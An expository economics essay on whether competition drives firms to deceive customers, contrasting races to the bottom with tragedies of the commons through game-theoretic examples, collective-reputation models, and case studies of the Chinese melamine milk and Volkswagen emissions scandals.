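# Deception and competition in markets: when the tragedy of the commons applies and when it does not

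## The question, and the games used to answer it

A firm deceives its customers when, for profit, it leads them to a false belief about price, quality or need by making a false statement or hiding something. Examples are a garage that replaces a sound part and a hotel that leaves a compulsory fee out of its advertised price. Economists have long disagreed about how competition affects deception. One common argument is that firms that deceive can charge less or promise more than honest firms, which then lose sales. The honest firms must copy the deceivers or close, until every firm still trading deceives. People who argue this way often call the result a tragedy of the commons, comparing the market to a shared pasture that herders ruin by each adding one more cow.

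The comparison to a tragedy of the commons fits only some markets, and it conflates two ideas. In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its standard of honesty because its rivals have lowered theirs or may do so. In a tragedy of the commons, each user gains by overusing a shared resource, but the loss falls on all users, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. A market can have either one without the other. The difference matters because a remedy that protects a shared resource does nothing in a market without one.

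### The fishery and the pasture

The modern economics of the commons began with the study of fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch minus every cost of catching it, including the crew's ordinary wages.

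An invented example shows how the rent is lost. Suppose a boat costs 8 a day to run, and that with $n$ boats on a fishing ground each lands fish worth $20 - n$ a day. With six boats, each lands fish worth 14 and makes a profit of 6, for a total of 36, which is the most the ground can yield. A seventh boat would still make a profit of 5, so its owner sends it out, but it cuts the catch of the other six by 1 each, and the total profit falls to 35. This loss of 6 to the other boats is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in making it. Boats keep coming until there are twelve, when each lands fish worth 8 and nobody makes a profit. A single owner of the ground would have stopped at six boats, but without one nobody has the power to limit the number, and Gordon thought this was why fishermen are not wealthy although the sea is so rich.

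Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the idea famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. Hardin took the example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist of the 1830s who had asked why cattle on common land were so stunted. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin mentions neither Gordon nor Anthony Scott, the two economists usually credited with the theory. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gives an account that is nearly the same as the common argument about deceptive firms. In it, a cheat gains by taking too much, then honest users see that they are losing out and do the same, which ruins the commons.

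Hardin blamed the ruin of a commons on individual freedom in a world of limited capacity. In *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, Karpoff (2021) argues that Gordon had correctly identified the cause fourteen years before Hardin: nobody can keep anybody else out. Even two fishers racing for the best spot can waste part of the fishery's value, and one fisher's restraint does not help, because someone else catches the fish left behind. Karpoff's account is more useful for markets because it directs attention to whether firms draw on a resource that none of them can keep the others from using.

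Many real commons do not end in ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent decades collecting cases. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. The successful groups had decided who could use the resource and how to share it, and they watched one another and punished those who broke the rules.

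Ostrom's laboratory experiments help to show when the tragedy of the commons occurs. Eight players each decided how much to put into a common fund whose return fell as the total rose. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens altogether, but self-interested play was predicted to produce a total of 64. Players who could not talk to each other put in even more than that. When players could talk face to face, their joint earnings rose substantially, even though their promises were not binding. Groups that chose their own system of fines earned about 90 percent of the possible maximum. Hardin's account is therefore a fair description of herders who cannot talk to, watch or punish each other. Sellers are in that position in some trades but not in others.

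### Ten firms, three cases

In a market, firms take the place of the herders. In an invented example, ten firms bottle olive oil, and a firm that cuts its oil with something cheaper and labels it pure earns an extra 5. If customers discover that the oil was bad, future sales fall by 20. Whether the tragedy of the commons applies depends on which firms bear that loss.

Suppose customers find out that some oil is adulterated but cannot tell whose. They buy less olive oil of every brand, and the loss spreads evenly, 2 to each firm. The deceiver gains 5, loses 2 and comes out 3 ahead. The nine others lose 2 each for something they did not do. The results for different numbers of deceivers, measured against a market in which all ten are honest, are these:

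| Firms deceiving | Result for each deceiver | Result for each honest firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | −6 |
| 9 | −13 | −18 |
| 10 | −15 | – |

A single firm chooses between its result as an honest firm and its result one row further down as a deceiver. Deceiving raises its result from 0 to +3 if nobody else deceives, from −4 to −1 if two others do, and from −18 to −15 if all nine others do. In general, when $k$ others deceive, honesty yields $-2k$ and deception yields $5 - 2(k+1) = 3 - 2k$, so deceiving is better by 3 whatever the others do. Yet once three firms deceive, even the deceivers are worse off than they would have been in an honest market, and when all ten deceive, each loses 15.

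A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only one in this game is for all ten firms to deceive. The game is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each firm does best by deceiving regardless of what the others do, but all of them do worse when they all deceive than if none did. It is also a true commons, because the firms use up their shared reputation, which is what customers believe about a group of firms they cannot fully tell apart.

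The result depends on the numbers in a simple way. Write $g$ for the gain from deceiving, $D$ for the damage and $n$ for the number of firms. With the damage spread evenly, there is a tragedy when

$$\frac{D}{n} < g < D.$$

The left-hand inequality means that deception is profitable for the individual firm, and the right-hand one means that it causes a net loss for the firms as a group. With three bottlers instead of ten, each would bear 6.67 of the damage its deception caused, more than the 5 it would gain, so all three would stay honest. Adding rivals can therefore increase deception even if no firm becomes greedier.

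In the next case, customers can read the label and remember it. Economists call this traceability, the ability to connect good or bad quality with the firm that produced it. A bottler that deceives now gains 5 but bears the whole 20 in damage, so it ends up 15 worse off. Honesty is the better choice whatever the others do, and if disappointed customers move to an honest bottler, that bottler gains from its rival's exposure. Tracing can be imperfect and still keep a firm honest, as long as the firm expects to bear more than a quarter of the damage, which is more than the 5 it would gain. The firm must also have future business worth protecting. A bottler that plans to close next month, or that makes no profit on its honest sales, has little to lose from being caught.

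Finally, suppose that customers never find out. The bottlers lose no future custom, so each gains 5 by deceiving, even when all ten do it. Customers bear the whole loss, and no shared resource is depleted. All ten bottlers deceive in the commons case too, so counting dishonest labels would not distinguish the two cases. An honesty rule that bound every bottler would leave each of them 15 better off if they shared a reputation, but 5 worse off if customers never learned the truth. In the second case, a trade association would have reason to lobby against the rule.

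Which of these cases is possible often depends on the kind of product. An experience good is one whose quality the buyer learns only after buying it, such as a restaurant meal. The diner knows which restaurant served a bad dinner and can stay away. A shopper who gets a tasteless tomato from a mixed crate also learns its quality, but not which farm to avoid. With a credence good, the buyer may never learn the quality or whether the purchase was necessary. A driver whose car runs well after a repair cannot tell whether it would have run equally well without it.

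Customers also differ in sophistication. Naive customers overlook a hidden charge or flaw, while sophisticated customers take it into account. The same market may have both, so a fee that deceives one buyer may be expected by another. To analyse a particular market, we therefore need to establish whether customers discover the deception and, if they do, whom they blame.

### Does competition spread deception or punish it?

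In the common argument, honest firms hold out for a while and then give in because their rivals deceive. The olive oil commons does not capture this, because each bottler would deceive even if the other nine were honest. To capture it, a game needs a rival's deception to change an honest firm's decision.

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) describes one way it can. Suppose a firm's owner cares about behaving well but, as with most things people pay for, buys less good conduct when poorer. A competitor then cuts its costs disreputably, for instance by bribing a customs officer so that it pays less than the proper duty on its imports. The competitor lowers its prices, the market price follows, and the honest owner's income falls. An owner who would have given up 10 out of an income of 100 for a clear conscience may not give up 10 out of 20, and if competition leaves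 no profit at all, the owner must either bribe or close. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, and it does not require a shared resource.

Shleifer applies the reasoning to child labour, corruption, executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. Only the manipulation of earnings is clearly deception, and it deceives investors rather than customers. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, a company that reported faster growth had a higher share price, which let it raise capital more cheaply and use its shares to buy other companies. A company that reported soberly risked being bought. Shleifer considers the objection that investors eventually discover the truth and punish the manipulators, but does not find it compelling, because the honest company may not survive as an independent firm for long enough. This is equivalent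 to customers in the olive oil example tracing the deception too late.

The essay nonetheless ends optimistically. Shleifer argues that competition makes societies richer and that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, and he expects this effect to prevail in the long run. Even if he is right, this gives no reason to think that a cheat in a particular market loses business to an honest rival. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the pessimistic half of the essay more directly. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge an act by its consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually scrupulous suppliers.

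The older view is that competition discourages cheating. Adam Smith told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day stands to lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain from any one trick. Smith thought people who seldom deal with one another are readier to cheat, and gave ambassadors as an example. The legal scholar Richard Posner gave the view its modern form in 1973. According to *Rather bait than switch* (Nagler, 1993), Posner listed four checks on deceptive sellers apart from public regulators: buyers know enough to disbelieve many false claims; sellers who depend on repeat business need a good reputation; rivals gain customers by exposing false advertisements; and victims can sue.

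Nagler objects that all four depend on buyers using their full intelligence on every purchase. Thinking a purchase through takes effort, and people have many purchases to make, so they often go by intuition, which an advertisement can mislead. Afterwards they may prefer not to know they were fooled, because evidence of their own foolishness causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Nagler cites a 1957 study in which Ehrlich and colleagues found that people uneasy about a purchase selectively read advertisements that told them they had chosen well. Buyers who will not admit they were fooled do not warn their neighbours or call a lawyer, and they have little patience for a rival firm's rebuttal.

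Nagler builds this into a model with two firms and two customers, each customer suited to a different brand. A customer can make the effort to choose carefully, or she can rely on the advertising without any effort and risk getting the wrong brand, which she then returns only after a delay. When the effort required falls within a plausible range, the firms deceive at least some of the time, and society as a whole is worse off. The model shows that Posner's checks can fail, but it doesn't estimate how often. It also adds a reason why customers in some markets never find out they were deceived: they may have the evidence at home but prefer not to look at it.

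## When firms share one reputation

In the olive oil example, deception led to a tragedy of the commons when customers knew that some of the oil was bad but could not tell whose. Economic theory about such markets begins with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars. Akerlof noticed that when buyers judge a product by the average for its whole market, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group rather than to the one who supplied it. Each seller therefore has reason to offer lower quality, and the average falls.

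### Why nobody buys the used cars

In Akerlof's example, one group of people owns all the cars, and a second group, the potential buyers, has none. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. A car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so both could gain from a sale. The same is true of every other car. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

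Suppose buyers expect an average car, with a quality of 1, and offer 1.5 for it. Anyone whose car is better than 1.5 keeps it. The cars still for sale have an average quality of 0.75, so buyers will pay only 1.125. At that price more owners withdraw, the average falls to about 0.56, and buyers will pay about 0.84. In the end no car sells, because at any price $p$ up to 2 the cars for sale have an average quality of $p/2$ and are worth only $3p/4$ to a buyer. The collapse is complete only because of the numbers Akerlof chose. If buyers valued cars at two and a half times their quality, every car could sell.

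Akerlof regarded this collapse as the main cost of dishonesty. People who pass off bad goods as good cheat their buyers and also drive out honest trade between other people.

The result resembles the common argument about deceptive firms, except that Akerlof's honest sellers leave the market rather than start deceiving. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the terms on offer attract the worst sellers and put off the best. It can fill a market with bad goods even if no sellers respond by making their own goods worse. We need a model in which firms choose their quality to find out whether a shared reputation also leads them to lower it.

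### A reputation that firms can use up

*Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) models a shared reputation much as Gordon modeled a fishery, as a stock that many users can run down. Its main example is the Washington apple. A shopper can see from the sticker that an apple comes from Washington State, but often cannot tell which grower produced it.

The model has $N$ identical firms, and no others can enter. Each sells one unit at a time at a price $p(R)$, which rises with the group's reputation $R$. Firm $i$ chooses a quality $q_i$ and pays a cost $c(q_i)$, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers find out the average quality only after a delay, so reputation moves gradually towards it:

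$$\dot R = \lambda\left(\frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N} - R\right)$$

Here $\dot R$ is the rate at which reputation changes, and $\lambda$ is the speed at which customers learn. If the apples are on average worse than their reputation, the reputation falls. Until it matches their actual quality, a grower can sell poor apples at a price based on earlier, better ones. Winfree and McCluskey call this extracting reputation. It is deception in the sense used here if the grower passes the apples off as the usual quality, since customers then pay for something better than they get.

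Each firm maximises its profit over time, marking down future money at a discount rate $r$. Winfree and McCluskey find that the market settles where

$$p'(R^*) = \left(1 + \frac{rN}{\lambda}\right)c'(q^*), \qquad R^* = q^*.$$

The stars mark values in the steady state, where nothing changes. The term $p'(R^*)$ is the extra price that a slightly better reputation brings, and $c'(q^*)$ is the extra cost of slightly better quality. A firm that received the whole reward immediately would improve its quality until the two were equal. The fraction $rN/\lambda$ measures how far the firm stops short of that quality. It grows with $r$, because the firm pays for quality now and is rewarded later, and shrinks with $\lambda$, because faster learning shortens the wait. It also grows with $N$, because a firm pays the full cost of its own quality, which makes up only $1/N$ of the average.

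Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of the effect. Let $p = 20\sqrt{R}$, $c = q^2/2$ and $r/\lambda = 0.1$. Then $p' = 10/\sqrt{R}$ and $c' = q$, so the condition becomes

$$q^{3/2} = \frac{10}{1 + 0.1N}.$$

A single firm chooses a quality of about 4.4. Quality falls to about 2.9 with 10 firms and about 1.4 with 50, and profit per firm falls from 32.3 to 29.9 and then to 22.7. The single firm does best because it owns the entire reputation, as a sole owner of the fishing ground would own all the fish. With 50 firms, every firm would earn more if they could all commit to a quality of 4.4, so the tragedy of the commons applies here.

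In the steady state, $R^* = q^*$, so customers expect exactly the quality they get. They were deceived while the reputation was declining, but once it has settled, they are buying mediocre apples at a price that suits mediocre apples. A market can therefore suffer the full tragedy even when no one is being deceived.

### What rivals do when the reputation slips

One step in this derivation is invalid. To choose its quality, a firm has to predict how its rivals will react to a change in the group's reputation. Winfree and McCluskey write the rivals' quality as a function of reputation, $\phi(R)$, and need to know its slope. They reason that in a steady state $\phi(R) = R$, so the slope must be 1. But the equality holds only at the steady state, and two curves can cross at a point without having the same slope there.

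If we leave the slope open and call it $s$, the condition becomes

$$p'(R^*) = \left[N\left(1 + \frac{r}{\lambda}\right) - (N-1)s\right]c'(q^*).$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives the published formula. If rivals do not react at all, $s = 0$ and the condition is $p' = N(1 + r/\lambda)c'$. With the same invented numbers, the difference is large:

| Number of firms | Quality if rivals follow reputation fully ($s = 1$) | Quality if rivals do not react ($s = 0$) |
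|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

When rivals fully adjust their quality to match the shared reputation, one careless grower eventually brings everyone down to its own level, though this takes $N$ times as long as ruining a reputation of its own would. The grower eventually suffers the whole decline, so the number of firms matters only because firms are impatient. If rivals instead keep their quality fixed, the careless grower can never lower the reputation by more than $1/N$ of its own shortfall, because the others' quality continues to support it.

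Here, a firm is more tempted to cheat when it expects its rivals to stay honest, and the prospect that they would lower their own standards in response discourages cheating. This fits poorly with the usual account of races to the bottom, in which honest firms could prevent the problem by staying honest.

Quality falls as firms are added for any slope below $1 + r/\lambda$, so Winfree and McCluskey are right about the direction of the effect but not its size. A stable market needs a slope below 1, because at exactly 1 nothing would bring the reputation back to its old level after a small shock. The published formula therefore understates the harm. It may also overstate the value of better-informed customers. If customers learned ten times as fast, quality with 50 firms would rise from 1.4 to 3.5 under the published formula, but would stay at about 0.3 if rivals did not react, because the average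 that customers learn would hardly depend on what any one firm does.

The evidence from Washington fits the model but tests it only weakly. The state's grading system rewarded colour, shape and size and mostly ignored taste. Winfree and McCluskey cite a study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro, who used monthly market data from 1996 to 1999 and found that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. Some growers also wanted to sell the previous year's apples, by then soft from storage, to shoppers who believed they were fresh. The industry lobbied for a law against this, and a packing house went to court to continue the practice. The dispute is good evidence that what was profitable for one firm hurt the group. But the model's central prediction is about the number of growers, and a declining reputation in one state over four years cannot show that fewer growers would have produced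 better apples.

### Newcomers who inherit a bad name

Customers often know some, but not all, of what an individual firm does. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models groups in which outsiders observe each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they also judge a member by how the group has behaved. A member deciding whether to be honest has to consider both its own record and the group's.

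A newcomer to a group with a bad past faces suspicion he did nothing to earn. If customers will not trust him with valuable business however he behaves, he gains little from honesty and may as well cheat. His cheating then gives customers a reason to distrust the next newcomer. Tirole finds that new members may suffer for the "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have left, and he works out when a group can rebuild its reputation. According to Winfree and McCluskey, the groups in Tirole's model settle into low corruption only when outsiders have good information about individuals.

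This comes closer to a race to the bottom than anything in the olive oil game. In Tirole's model, past deception by some members makes customers suspicious of the others, who then have less to gain from honesty. A firm that would otherwise have been honest can therefore turn to deception, even if no firm undercuts another.

A group can also get a bad name without any history of misconduct. *Export Industry Policy and Reputational Comparative Advantage* (Chisik, 2001) shows that two otherwise identical countries can have different but accurate reputations for quality, because expectations are self-fulfilling. If foreigners expect shoddy goods and pay accordingly, few producers find it worthwhile to make better ones. In principle, a change in expectations could be enough to rescue such a country, whereas Tirole's group has to overcome its actual record.

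### When a shared name raises quality

Champagne suggests that firms don't always use up a shared reputation. More than 16,000 growers and 300 Champagne houses sell under that name (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, *Collective Quality*, 2024), and it is probably the most famous wine in the world. Rules and inspections may be part of the reason, but several economists argue that sharing a name can improve quality even without them.

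One reason is that customers see too little of a small firm to form an opinion of it. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with 40 firms. Ten are able firms, which make a good product 95 percent of the time if they invest in quality and 40 percent of the time if they don't. The other 30 make a good product 40 percent of the time whether or not they invest. A good product is worth 1 to a buyer, and investing costs 0.14. Buyers see one round of results before they decide what to pay in the next round.

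An able firm on its own does not invest, because investing would raise its expected future revenue by only about 0.12. If it shares a name with two other able firms that invest, the gain rises to 0.19, so it invests. Each member of the shared brand has more to lose from a failure than it would alone, because buyers infer more from that failure. Buyers put the chance that a lone firm is able at about 44 percent after one good product and about 3 percent after a bad one. For a shared brand, they put the chance at about 80 percent after three good products out of three and about 12 percent if one of the three fails.

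The benefit is limited to small brands. In this example, brands of two to five firms invest and larger ones do not, because buyers of a large brand expect a few failures anyway and hardly notice one more. Fishman and colleagues also assume that a brand's founder can recognise able firms, though buyers cannot, and their result holds only if investment greatly improves quality.

Fishman and colleagues cite two studies with similar results. In the Italian wine industry, Castriota and Delmastro found that a shared brand's reputation was better when it covered more bottles but worse when it had more producers. In a laboratory experiment, Huck and Lünser found that more sellers invested in quality when buyers saw the average record of all sellers than when they saw only the record of the seller they were buying from. Average quality declined as the number of sellers rose. Fishman and colleagues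 speculate that Champagne's natural boundaries happen to enclose about the right number of producers, which is hard to believe given that the region has 16,000 growers.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) starts from a different problem, that a firm with an excellent reputation may stop trying. Suppose a limousine company has two drivers. If it publishes reviews under each driver's name, a driver with a perfect record gains little from another good review and may make less effort. If it publishes the reviews without names, customers can never be quite sure about either driver, so both still gain from good reviews. The drawback is that each driver can leave the effort to the other. Neeman and colleagues find that this drawback matters more in the long run, and that a shared name gives stronger incentives if firms are sufficiently impatient. A shared name tends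 to work better in markets where most firms are competent than in markets where most are not, although the latter have more need of stronger incentives.

In a business such as a restaurant chain, the owner affects quality at every branch, while each local operator affects it at only one. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2023) shows that pooling results from different markets under one brand gives better information about the owner, and so gives the owner more reason to do its job well. The local operators, however, free-ride. Some evidence supports both effects. Fishman and colleagues cite work by Jin and Leslie suggesting that chain restaurants may have better hygiene than independent ones because they have a chain's name to protect, but that franchisees take less care over hygiene than chain-owned branches.

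The most surprising argument is that free-riding by some firms can make others work harder. In the model by Fleckinger and colleagues, producers differ in what good quality costs them, and experts spot some of the good products and recommend them. Everything else sells at a price that reflects the group's reputation $\mu$. If experts spot a good product with probability $e$, a producer with cost $\theta$ chooses good quality when

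$$\theta \le e(1 - \mu).$$

The better the group's reputation, the less a producer gains from a recommendation. High-cost members who free-ride keep that reputation low, which makes a recommendation more valuable to everyone else.

Suppose that costs range evenly from 0 to 1 and that experts spot half of the good products. Under a shared name, the 38 percent of producers with the lowest costs make good products and the rest do not. If buyers knew each producer's costs, only about 31 percent of products would be good, because producers whom buyers trusted would be tempted to exploit that trust. But the producers with the lowest costs want to leave the group, since a producer with almost no costs earns about 0.62 in it and would earn about 1 alone. Fleckinger and colleagues show that payments between members could hold the group together.

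These models show that a shared reputation does not always lower quality, but they are a weaker defence of markets in which firms deceive. Fleckinger and colleagues concentrate on markets where only good news comes out, as with wine reviews, and they acknowledge that bad news comes out instead in cases of fraud and corruption. The model by Fishman and colleagues requires buyers to notice a single failure, which is plausible with a handful of producers but not with thousands.

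The models on both sides of the argument also leave out price competition. Winfree and McCluskey make the price depend only on reputation, and Fishman, Neeman and Fleckinger all let firms charge buyers the full amount they are willing to pay, so no firm can win customers by undercutting another. The number of firms using one name is what lowers quality in these models, and it would do so even if the firms never competed for a sale.

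### The Chinese milk scandal

A shared reputation matters in practice only if exposing one firm's deception reduces other firms' sales. Economists have measured this spillover after two large scandals.

In September 2008, news emerged that Chinese milk contained melamine, a chemical used in plastics and fertilisers. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, which standard protein tests measure, so a supplier could water down milk, add melamine and still pass. According to Food Safety News (2010), the tainted milk powder sickened or killed more than 294,000 infants.

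Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, studied what happened to exports. They combined customs records for firms and products with the government's inspection reports to separate firms whose products were contaminated from firms that inspectors had cleared and firms they had not inspected. The export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84 percent relative to the trend for Chinese industry as a whole. The spillover onto firms that were not contaminated was 64 percent as large as this direct effect.

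Firms that had passed inspection did no better than firms that had never been inspected. Either foreign buyers did not know which firms had passed or they did not believe the inspectors. Disbelief would have been understandable, because melamine turned up again in milk from the Shanghai Panda company at the end of 2009, according to Food Safety News.

Bai and colleagues found that the spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about which firms were involved, as one would expect if traceability protects honest firms. It was larger for new exporters than for established ones, which fits Tirole's account of newcomers with no record of their own to set against the group's. However, some of the loss may have had little to do with shoppers' beliefs, because several countries banned Chinese dairy products, which kept out clean milk as well as tainted milk.

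Judging by these figures, one firm's deception could also weaken another firm's reasons for honesty. A dairy that expects no scandal unless it causes one stands to lose the full 84 percent if it is caught. If it expects its rivals to be caught anyway, it expects to suffer the spillover even if its own milk is pure, so staying honest saves it only the remaining 36 percent of the direct effect. A firm that would have stayed honest among honest rivals might reasonably decide that honesty was no longer worth the cost. A spillover this large makes a race to the bottom possible, though Bai and colleagues did not test whether any dairy reasoned this way.

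There may have been a second commons further up the supply chain. The Nation's *Milk Scandal Taints China's Self-Image* describes Chinese milk as coming from many small, scattered producers and traders, with the melamine entering somewhere along the way. A farmer whose milk is pooled in a tank with everybody else's is in much the same position as the olive oil bottlers, even if the company that collects the milk has a famous brand. Bai and colleagues also found that the structure of the supply chain mattered, especially where the links between suppliers and processors were fragmented.

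### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them appear to meet emissions limits during tests, although they emitted more on the road. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) examines how this affected the US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, which had not been accused. The scandal might have hurt all three because German carmakers had spent years advertising "German engineering".

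A scandal at one firm affects a rival in two opposite ways. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen buy a BMW instead, while others lose faith in German cars and buy neither. Sales figures show only the combined effect, which makes it difficult to measure each one separately.

Bachmann and colleagues first compared the change in sales growth at the three makers with the change at non-German makers, leaving out Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche. After the scandal, growth at the three makers fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the non-German makers. Excluding diesel vehicles made little difference, which suggests that buyers were not just avoiding diesel. The comparison probably understates the spillover, since BMW and Mercedes-Benz are likely to have gained more of Volkswagen's lost customers than Ford or Toyota did.

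To separate the two effects, they estimated a model of what American households buy. It drew on sales from 2010 to 2016, leaving out 2015, and on surveys in which new owners named both the vehicle they had bought and the one they had considered most seriously besides it. Second choices reveal where Volkswagen's customers would probably go. Bachmann and colleagues then took the market of 2014 and calculated how sales would have changed with the effects of the scandal switched on or off:

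| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Change in annual US sales | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover from the scandal | −34.6% | −244,607 |
| Buyers leaving Volkswagen | +11.0% | +77,342 |
| Changed attitudes to diesel | +0.2% | +1,300 |
| Total | −23.5% | −165,965 |

The direction of the spillover is better established than its size. The estimate behind the 34.6 percent is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although it is significant when the researchers describe the vehicles by their median specification instead of the lowest. The model's total loss of 23.5 percent is also far larger than the 9.2 points in the simple comparison. These figures come from a 2021 revision. The July 2019 version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* put the total at about 105,000 vehicles, and part of that came from buyers turning away from diesel, an effect that is almost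 absent from the revision.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that the scandal damaged a reputation BMW and Mercedes-Benz shared with Volkswagen, rather than making customers suspect that they had cheated too. The university test that led to the scandal had included a BMW, which passed. Google searches for BMW and Mercedes did not jump as searches for Volkswagen did. On Twitter, the share of negative posts about Volkswagen rose steeply, while the other German makers received fewer positive posts but no increase in negative ones. The distinction matters less for the theory of the commons than it might seem, because in either case customers used what they had learned about one firm to judge others they saw as similar, and those others lost sales.

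The estimates imply that American, Japanese and Korean makers did gain from Volkswagen's fall in popularity, which raised their sales by 0.6 to 0.7 percent. Since German makers had only 8.1 percent of the American market, even this small increase amounted to many cars. Whether a rival profits from a scandal therefore depends on whether customers group it with the culprit. The news could help a carmaker in Detroit and hurt one in Munich, although both competed with Volkswagen and neither was accused.

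A spillover this large shows that firms can impose heavy losses on one another by deceiving, but not that they deceive because others share the losses. Volkswagen's own losses were large. American buyers' valuation of its cars fell by an average of $3,057, compared with $2,057 for the other German makers, and the company set aside more than $18 billion for fines and settlements. If Volkswagen had expected such losses, sharing a reputation with BMW would hardly have made the fraud worthwhile. A likelier explanation is that Volkswagen did not expect to be caught, and the fraud went undetected for about six years.

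## How trade groups and platforms protect a shared reputation

Firms that share a reputation have a reason to police one another. Winfree and McCluskey consider two ways Washington's apple growers could do this. The growers could agree on a minimum quality, or threaten to let quality fall across the whole state whenever one of them cheats.

### A minimum quality

The best minimum quality standard for the growers is the quality that a single owner would choose. In the invented example with 50 growers, requiring that quality, 4.4, would raise each grower's profit from 22.7 to 32.3. Winfree and McCluskey compare this to a cartel whose members keep quality high instead of restricting output. They contrast their result with earlier work by Bockstael, who concluded that minimum standards could not raise producers' returns. Her analysis did not include a shared reputation.

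The growers' costs rise before the price does. With the same numbers, each grower's cost jumps from about 1 to 9.5 when the rule takes effect, while shoppers still pay the old price of about 24. Profit drops to about 14 and recovers only as shoppers notice the better apples and the price climbs towards 42. A patient grower comes out well ahead, but one who plans to sell the orchard next year would do better to vote against the rule. The claim that every firm gains also depends on the model's assumption that all firms are identical. A grower on poor land might find the standard too expensive to meet.

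Somebody also has to check that the fruit meets the standard before the grower hands it over. This is practical for apples because an infrared sorter can measure dissolved sugars and an acoustic sensor can measure firmness. The law may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. Washington's law against selling old apples as fresh was a crude minimum standard, and in September 2002 a county judge sided with the packing house that had challenged it.

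### Threatening a quality war

Growers can also agree on a plan that doesn't require anyone to inspect apples. They all produce good fruit as long as the state's reputation stays at or above an agreed level. If it falls below that level, they all switch for a fixed period to the lower quality they would choose without an agreement, then return to good fruit. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. It deters a grower from cheating if the money saved by cheating is worth less than the profits lost while the reputation is down.

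Each grower has a strong temptation to cheat. If one of the 50 growers in the example stopped bothering about quality while the rest kept theirs at 4.4, it would save nearly all of its cost of 9.5 per unit, and the price would eventually fall by only about 0.4. The group's reputation would fall by about 2 percent, which would be hard to tell from the effect of a wet summer. A trigger sensitive enough to catch one cheat would also go off when nobody had cheated, and every grower would be punished because nobody would know whom to blame.

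Winfree and McCluskey themselves note that the threat may not be credible, because growers must still want to carry it out when the time comes. Firms can end a price war by raising their prices again, but a quality war does lasting damage. Shoppers who bought mealy apples in the winter will pay less in the spring, even if the spring apples are excellent. The slower the reputation recovers, the more the honest growers lose by punishing a cheat, and the more reason they have not to do it. The threat does little to deter a grower who expects them to let the cheating go.

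Winfree and McCluskey suggest that growers could stop using the "Washington Apple" sticker during a punishment, which might protect the name from some of the damage. But they doubt the threat of punishment would work with so many growers, because large cartels are hard to hold together. They think minimum standards may suit large groups better.

### The bankers of New York

Bankers in nineteenth-century New York dealt with the problem more directly, by inspecting each other's books. Ordinary depositors could not easily judge whether a bank was sound, so bad news about a few banks led them to withdraw their money from others as well. A run could ruin even a sound bank by forcing it to sell assets quickly at a discount. Yue and Ingram describe how the New York Clearing House Association responded in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. The case is about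 hidden risk more than outright deception, but the banks had the same problem as the apple growers.

The banks founded the association in 1853 to settle cheques and other payments among themselves. At first they also pooled their reserves, which gave cautious banks no reward and let reckless ones take bigger risks. From the 1870s the association issued loan certificates instead. In a panic, a member short of cash could borrow certificates and use them instead of currency to settle with other members, which left it more cash for its depositors. The borrower paid the lending banks 6 to 10 percent interest, which encouraged banks with spare reserves to lend and discouraged the others from borrowing more than they had to.

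The members could risk lending to one another because each knew a good deal about the others. Every bank had to keep high reserves and report its condition weekly, and the association could audit its books at any time, for example after a rumour. New members needed the approval of a majority. A bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis could lose its privileges or be expelled.

Yue and Ingram, in earlier work with Luo, estimated that the association reduced its members' failure rate by 56 percent, after correcting for the possibility that sounder banks were more likely to join. Between the association's founding and 1914, Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole also failed less often than before, and no more often than under the government regulation that followed. The comparison across periods is weaker evidence, because so much else in American banking changed between the 1850s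 and the First World War.

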